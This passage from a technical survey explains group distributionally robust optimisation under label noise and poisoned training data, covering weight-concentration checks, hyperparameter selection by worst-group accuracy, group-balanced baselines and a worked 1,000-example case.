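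This matters for security as well as for accidental errors. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied training sets in which an attacker had planted harmful examples. Methods that look for minorities without group labels also amplified the planted examples, and in one case the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspicious examples also removed minority examples, which in one case lowered group robustness from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that a standard heuristic for finding minorities cannot separate minority examples from planted ones.

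Even correct group definitions may not help if labels are often wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that flipping 30% of the Waterbirds labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. The group sizes suggest why. The training set has about 3,500 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. If the groups follow the recorded labels, flipping 30% of them moves about 1,050 landbirds into the "waterbirds on land" group and leaves only 39 of the original 56 waterbirds there, so about 96% of the group's labels are wrong. Even with 1% of labels flipped, about 35 of the group's 90 images would be landbirds.

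*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that wrong labels are unlikely to dominate the high-loss examples in every epoch, because their losses are erratic during training, whereas those of minority examples are consistently high. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its method of upweighting high-loss examples beat random upweighting when 10% and 20% of the labels were wrong. But CIFAR-10 has no rare groups like those in Waterbirds, so these tests do not show that the method can tell minority examples from wrong labels. A regularised model that never memorises a wrong label would also tend to give it a consistently high loss. The COMPAS experiment, where flipping 20% of the labels badly damaged DRO, is further evidence against the optimistic view.

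The argument about losses does not apply to a simple adversary, because it also uses the features, but such an adversary can still miss real failures. Suppose that a medical model fails on older men and younger women. A linear adversary given age and sex cannot select those two populations without also selecting one of the others, because the failure depends on the combination. The bottleneck version could represent the combination, but a strong penalty might prevent it from doing so. A simple adversary can also select mislabelled examples when the errors are systematic. The mislabelled landbirds in the original Waterbirds data come from only three species, and a shared species is the kind of simple feature that the adversary can use.

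Trimming fails when a real group has the highest loss. If the minority's loss in the 1,000-example data set were 6.0 instead of 1.0, trimming 1% would remove ten minority examples and leave every wrong label in place. This failure is most likely early in training, when the model relies on a misleading feature and confidently misclassifies the minority.

Extra information can identify mislabelled examples when losses alone cannot. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of carefully checked examples with group labels and weights the other data by how much they help the model on that set. Mislabelled and correctly labelled minority examples may both have high losses, but only the correctly labelled ones help. In the experiments, almost all mislabelled minority examples got weights near zero, while most of the correctly labelled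 ones got more weight than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even with 40% of the labels wrong in the data being reweighted. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the checked set.

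## Monitoring a training run and choosing the settings

A designer without a carefully checked set of examples can still find out whether the adversary has settled on bad data. High weight on a few groups is not a fault in itself, since group DRO should concentrate on a neglected minority. A run is over-pessimistic if the weight goes to data with nothing useful to learn and the model gets worse elsewhere as a result. Five checks help to decide this:

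1. Record how concentrated the weights are during training.
2. Repeat the run with several random seeds and compare the groups that receive the most weight.
3. Look at the top-weighted examples by hand.
4. Measure the loss of the top-weighted groups on held-out data and with a stronger model.
5. Compare the average and worst-group loss with those of ERM and of a simple group-balanced model.

### How concentrated the weights are

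The effective number of groups is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_g q_g^2}.$$

If $k$ groups share the weight equally, the effective number of groups is $k$. With 1,000 equal weights, the squares sum to 0.001 and the effective number is 1/0.001 = 1,000. With weights of 0.18 and 0.82, the squares sum to 0.0324 + 0.6724 = 0.7048 and the effective number is 1/0.7048, or about 1.4.

Those two weights come from the 1,000-example data set, with the two true groups and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$. The minority had 82% of the weight, as the designer intended, so a low effective number of groups is not a concern when there are few groups. The effective number of examples is more informative. It uses the same formula with each example's weight, $q_g/n_g$, instead of each group's weight. The table gives both effective numbers for several runs on this data set, along with the share of weight on the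 most heavily weighted 1% of examples, which is 1% in ordinary training.

| Groups | $\lambda$ | Effective groups | Effective examples | Weight on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two true groups | 0.2 | 1.4 | 148 | 8% |
| Groups of five | 0.2 | 30 | 148 | 10% |
| Single examples | 1 | 36 | 36 | 52% |
| Single examples | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The last two columns reveal the problem when each group is a single example, but not when each group has five. With groups of five, the figures are almost the same as for the two true groups, even though 49% of the weight is on the ten groups that contain a wrong label. Telling these two runs apart requires looking at the examples.

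Weights can also swing from one round to the next, so it is better to average them over an epoch before calculating any of this.

### Agreement between runs

To compare two seeds, the designer can list the ten highest-weighted groups from each run and count how many are on both lists. If 1,000 groups were ranked at random in each run, the lists would share 0.1 groups on average. If the seed also changes the clustering, the designer has to compare the highest-weighted examples instead.

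Low agreement suggests that the weights follow noise, but it can also mean that the groups are nearly tied, so the size of the gap between groups matters as much as which group is worst. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports an example with four groups, using coverage, which is how often a set of predicted labels includes the correct one. When each group had its own threshold, the group that was most often the worst was worst in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% for a four-way tie. Separate thresholds tend to equalise coverage, so the disagreement there was probably a good sign.

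High agreement between seeds is limited evidence, because a new seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the batches but not the training data. The runs can agree because they all share an unlucky sample or a wrong label.

### Telling the causes apart

To check for wrong labels, someone can relabel the 50 examples with the highest weights, mixed with 50 random ones, without seeing the recorded labels. If many more of the recorded labels are wrong among the high-weight examples than among the random ones, training is putting extra weight on outliers. If none of the 50 high-weight examples is mislabelled, the error rate among such examples is probably below 6%.

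High group losses caused by sampling noise should disappear on held-out data. Suppose again that 10,000 examples form 1,000 equally hard groups of ten, and that single losses have a standard deviation of 1. The 20 worst groups then have a mean loss about 0.77 above average by chance alone. On ten fresh examples per group, this difference should be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.07. Testing the 20 groups together makes the estimate more precise, since the mean loss on ten fresh examples from one group has a standard error of 0.32. The designer must also assign held-out examples to groups by their features, not their losses.

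If a group is unavoidably hard, its loss will stay high even for a stronger model, so training one is a useful check. The stronger model should put extra weight on the suspect groups, or it may neglect them too. If their held-out loss still doesn't fall, weighting them will probably gain little. This check has to come after the inspection, because wrong labels would also keep a stronger model's loss high.

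| Finding | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many top-weighted labels are wrong | Outliers | Correct the labels; otherwise use larger groups, a cap or trimming |
| The high loss disappears on held-out data | Sampling noise | Merge groups or strengthen the weight penalty |
| The labels are right, but a stronger model does no better | Unavoidable difficulty | Use excess loss |
| The labels are right, and a stronger model does better | A neglected minority | Keep the weight and collect more data |

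Real groups often have more than one problem. A blurred photograph is hard to classify and easy to mislabel, and the person relabelling it may not know the right answer either.

### Choosing settings by the worst group

The number of groups, the penalty $\lambda$, the CVaR fraction $\alpha$ and the trimmed fraction $\varepsilon$ all need values. The usual approach is to train a model with each candidate setting and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This brings back the original problem, because the worst of many measured accuracies is a noisy extreme. Picking the best candidate then adds a second one. If 16 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on a group with 50 validation examples, the best will seem about 10 points better than it is, assuming independent errors. (Errors on the same validation examples partly cancel, so the real bias is usually smaller.)

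*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested selection under realistic conditions. Most of its data sets had 1,000 images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Accuracy measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time scores 100% in a quarter of cases.

The results were erratic. In one task, recognising smiling faces despite a misleading watermark, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic method. The automatic labels were much less accurate, and only 20% of the images in one supposed minority group belonged there. The study used average group accuracy for selection, which is steadier than worst-group accuracy, but two images are too few to estimate either reliably.

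In a simulation in *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026), the benefit of tuning for the worst group depended on the amount of data. The simulation used a regression problem in which different settings minimised overall loss and worst-group loss. Tuning for the worst group lowered its loss with 26,000 training points but became unreliable with 260. With the smaller sample, one randomised algorithm had a higher worst-group loss than when it was tuned for overall loss.

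One way to allow for the noise is to ignore small differences. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) runs its method for several rounds and stops only when worst-group accuracy falls below the best so far, $p$, by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation examples in the worst group. For an accuracy of 82% and 100 examples, the margin is 7.5 points. The same margin could apply to settings. If two candidates are closer than that, the milder one is the safer choice, which means the larger $\lambda$ or $\alpha$, or the coarser groups. The formula covers the noise in one group, though, and the margin should be wider when the worst group is the lowest of hundreds.

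Choosing the settings well can't make up for a bad training objective. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their mixture of average and maximum loss that took the smoothed maximum over single examples. They chose its setting by worst-group validation accuracy, but the model's worst-group accuracy was still only 18.5%, while its average accuracy was 89.9%.

### Averaging over several poor groups

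Noise has less influence if the selection measure includes more than one poor group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, borrow a formula from search engines for this:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L_i^{\downarrow}}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The highest group loss gets a weight of 1, the second-highest 0.63 and the third-highest 0.5. When there are many groups, the same weights apply to percentiles of the groups instead of individual groups.

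They tested this on star ratings of online reviews, with each reviewer as a group. The validation and test sets had different reviewers, between 522 and 1,334 in each. They ranked 16 candidate models by each selection measure on the validation set, and compared each ranking with the models' true order by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the distance between the two rankings, where lower is better.

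| Selection measure | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst reviewer | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average over reviewers | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Rank-weighted, up to the 10th percentile | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |

Two random orderings of 16 models would be about 26 apart, so choosing by the worst reviewer was no better than chance on Amazon. Another problem was that 37.5% of the models tied on worst-group accuracy. Rank weighting did best on Amazon and IMDB. On Yelp it had to extend to the 50th percentile, which gave 12.2. Liu and colleagues have no rule for choosing this cutoff.

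A larger benchmark gave a similar result. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles, so that each class appeared mostly in one style during training. Each combination of class and style was a group. They trained models on equal numbers of examples from each group and chose the settings in three ways. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy, averaged over six data sets.

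| Groups | Chosen by overall accuracy | By the worst group | By the worst three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.3% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| 64 | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

With 16 or more groups, choosing settings by performance on the worst group gave lower worst-group accuracy than ignoring the groups. Averaging the worst three groups added four points at 64 groups, although about 40% of that gain came from one bird data set. The validation sets also had as many images of rare groups as of common ones, and few designers have validation sets like that.

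### Selecting without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected the final model for every method in its comparison by the best worst-group accuracy, measured with true group labels. Published results obtained this way are too optimistic for a designer who has no such labels.

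In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets. On six of the data sets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that picked the best worst-group test accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average, and 30.9 points below it on a set of chest X-rays. The gap was only 1.8 points on average, and 0.4 on the X-rays, when they stopped at the highest accuracy in the worst class.

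Worst-class accuracy can reveal a failing group if that group lowers the accuracy of its class, but it can miss a failure spread evenly over the classes. In half of the artificial data sets in the reproducibility study, a misleading feature matched the label for 98% of each class. A model that used only this feature would be 98% accurate in both classes and 0% accurate in both minority groups. On one of these data sets, which consists of tissue scans, the study's ordinary model had a validation accuracy of 99.0% and a worst-group test accuracy of 9.2%.

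Other substitutes can lower worst-group accuracy. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) chose the strength of its method by an information measure, subject to a limit on validation loss. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 points (interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that aiming for worst-group accuracy requires group labels or a well-justified proxy.

Designers can choose the number of clusters without labels, but it is hard to tell whether the choice is good. The criterion in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gave two clusters per class for every data set and seed. This result is stable, but getting the same answer every time may mean that the criterion is biased towards few clusters.

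A small labelled validation set is therefore probably worth its cost, especially if it includes extra examples of the groups that matter most.

### Group-balanced baselines

A robust method should beat both ERM and a model that gives every group equal weight. One version of the equal-weight baseline discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. This version needs coarse groups, because it leaves almost no data if one group has only two examples, and it removes nothing if every group has ten.

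In the benchmark by Mussard and colleagues, this baseline was usually as good as group DRO. Group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy on two data sets, one of dogs and one of plant diseases, but the baseline did better on both when there were 64 groups. Mussard and colleagues suggest that changing the weights during training overemphasises small or noisy groups. Poor selection may also have contributed, since they tuned every method by worst-group accuracy. With 144 groups, no method that trained without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any of eight data sets.

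Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used classes instead of groups. Across their 12 data sets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 57.8% for CVaR, 64.5% for group DRO over classes and 64.3% for class-balanced sampling. Balancing the classes only while retraining the last layer gave 66.1%.

Balancing the groups does not always work better than group DRO. In the reproducibility study, worst-group accuracy averaged 22% for ordinary models, 36% after retraining the last layer on balanced groups and 48% after group DRO. But the balanced set usually had only 32 images, and in most cases the ordinary model had already learned them perfectly, so retraining had little loss left to reduce.

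The reviews data are a rare test of group DRO with hundreds of groups. Compared with ERM, group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 12.0% to 8.0% on Amazon and from 15.0% to 10.8% on IMDB, but raised it from 18.0% to 27.0% on Yelp. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on all three. The worst-group figures are very noisy, since each Amazon reviewer in the test set had only 75 reviews and the four-point drop on Amazon is a difference of three reviews.

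The comparison should include the measure that matters in use as well as the loss. *STaR-DRO* lowered the average validation loss of the groups by 21.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and by 14.8% relative to standard group DRO. Standard group DRO therefore seems to have had a lower group loss than ordinary fine-tuning, even though its F1 scores were worse on three of four models.

### The 1,000 examples from start to finish

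Running the whole procedure on the data set of 1,000 examples requires losses that change with training. Suppose the model makes one prediction $c$ for all examples, and an example with target $t$ has a loss of $0.2 + 0.8(c-t)^2$. The target is 0 for the 890 ordinary examples, 1 for the 100 minority examples and −2.45 for the ten wrong labels. At $c = 0$, the losses are 0.2, 1.0 and 5.0, as before. For any fixed weights, the best prediction is the weighted average of the targets.

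The designer first runs DRO with one example per group and no penalty. This minimises the highest loss, which puts $c$ halfway between the extreme targets, at $c = -0.725$. Half the weight is then on the ten mislabelled examples and half on the minority. The effective number of examples is 36, and the ten examples with the most weight (the top 1%) have 50% of the total. The same ten come up with every seed, and when the designer inspects them, all are mislabelled.

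Next, the designer clusters the data into groups of at least 100 examples. If the clustering works, one group is the minority and the other contains the remaining 900 examples, including the wrong labels. The minority also has a higher loss on held-out data. A stronger model that could tell the two populations apart would reach a loss of 0.2 on both, so the difficulty is avoidable and the minority should get more weight.

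The designer then adds a penalty, with reference weights proportional to group size, and compares the results on a large held-out set with correct labels.

| Training | Weight on the minority | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DRO, one example per group | 50% | 0.82 | 2.58 |
| Two groups, $\lambda = 1$ | 16% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Two groups, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 31% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
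| Two groups, no penalty | 47% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Group-balanced | 50% | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The original run was over-pessimistic, since its average loss and worst-group loss were both higher than ERM's. It gave half the weight to the minority, as the group-balanced model did, but gave the other half to mislabelled examples, which pulled the prediction away from both populations.

If only the worst group matters, the group-balanced model is the best of the six, and it has nothing to tune. Group DRO without a penalty does slightly worse because the wrong labels make the majority look harder than it is. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the model gets more than half of the balanced model's improvement in the worst group, with less than a quarter of the increase in average loss. A fixed weight of 31% on the minority would have given the same model, so the designer has only replaced choosing a weight with choosing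 $\lambda$.

Correcting the ten labels after the inspection would have been simpler still. DRO with one example per group would then have reached a loss of 0.40 on both populations, the same as the group-balanced model on the corrected data.
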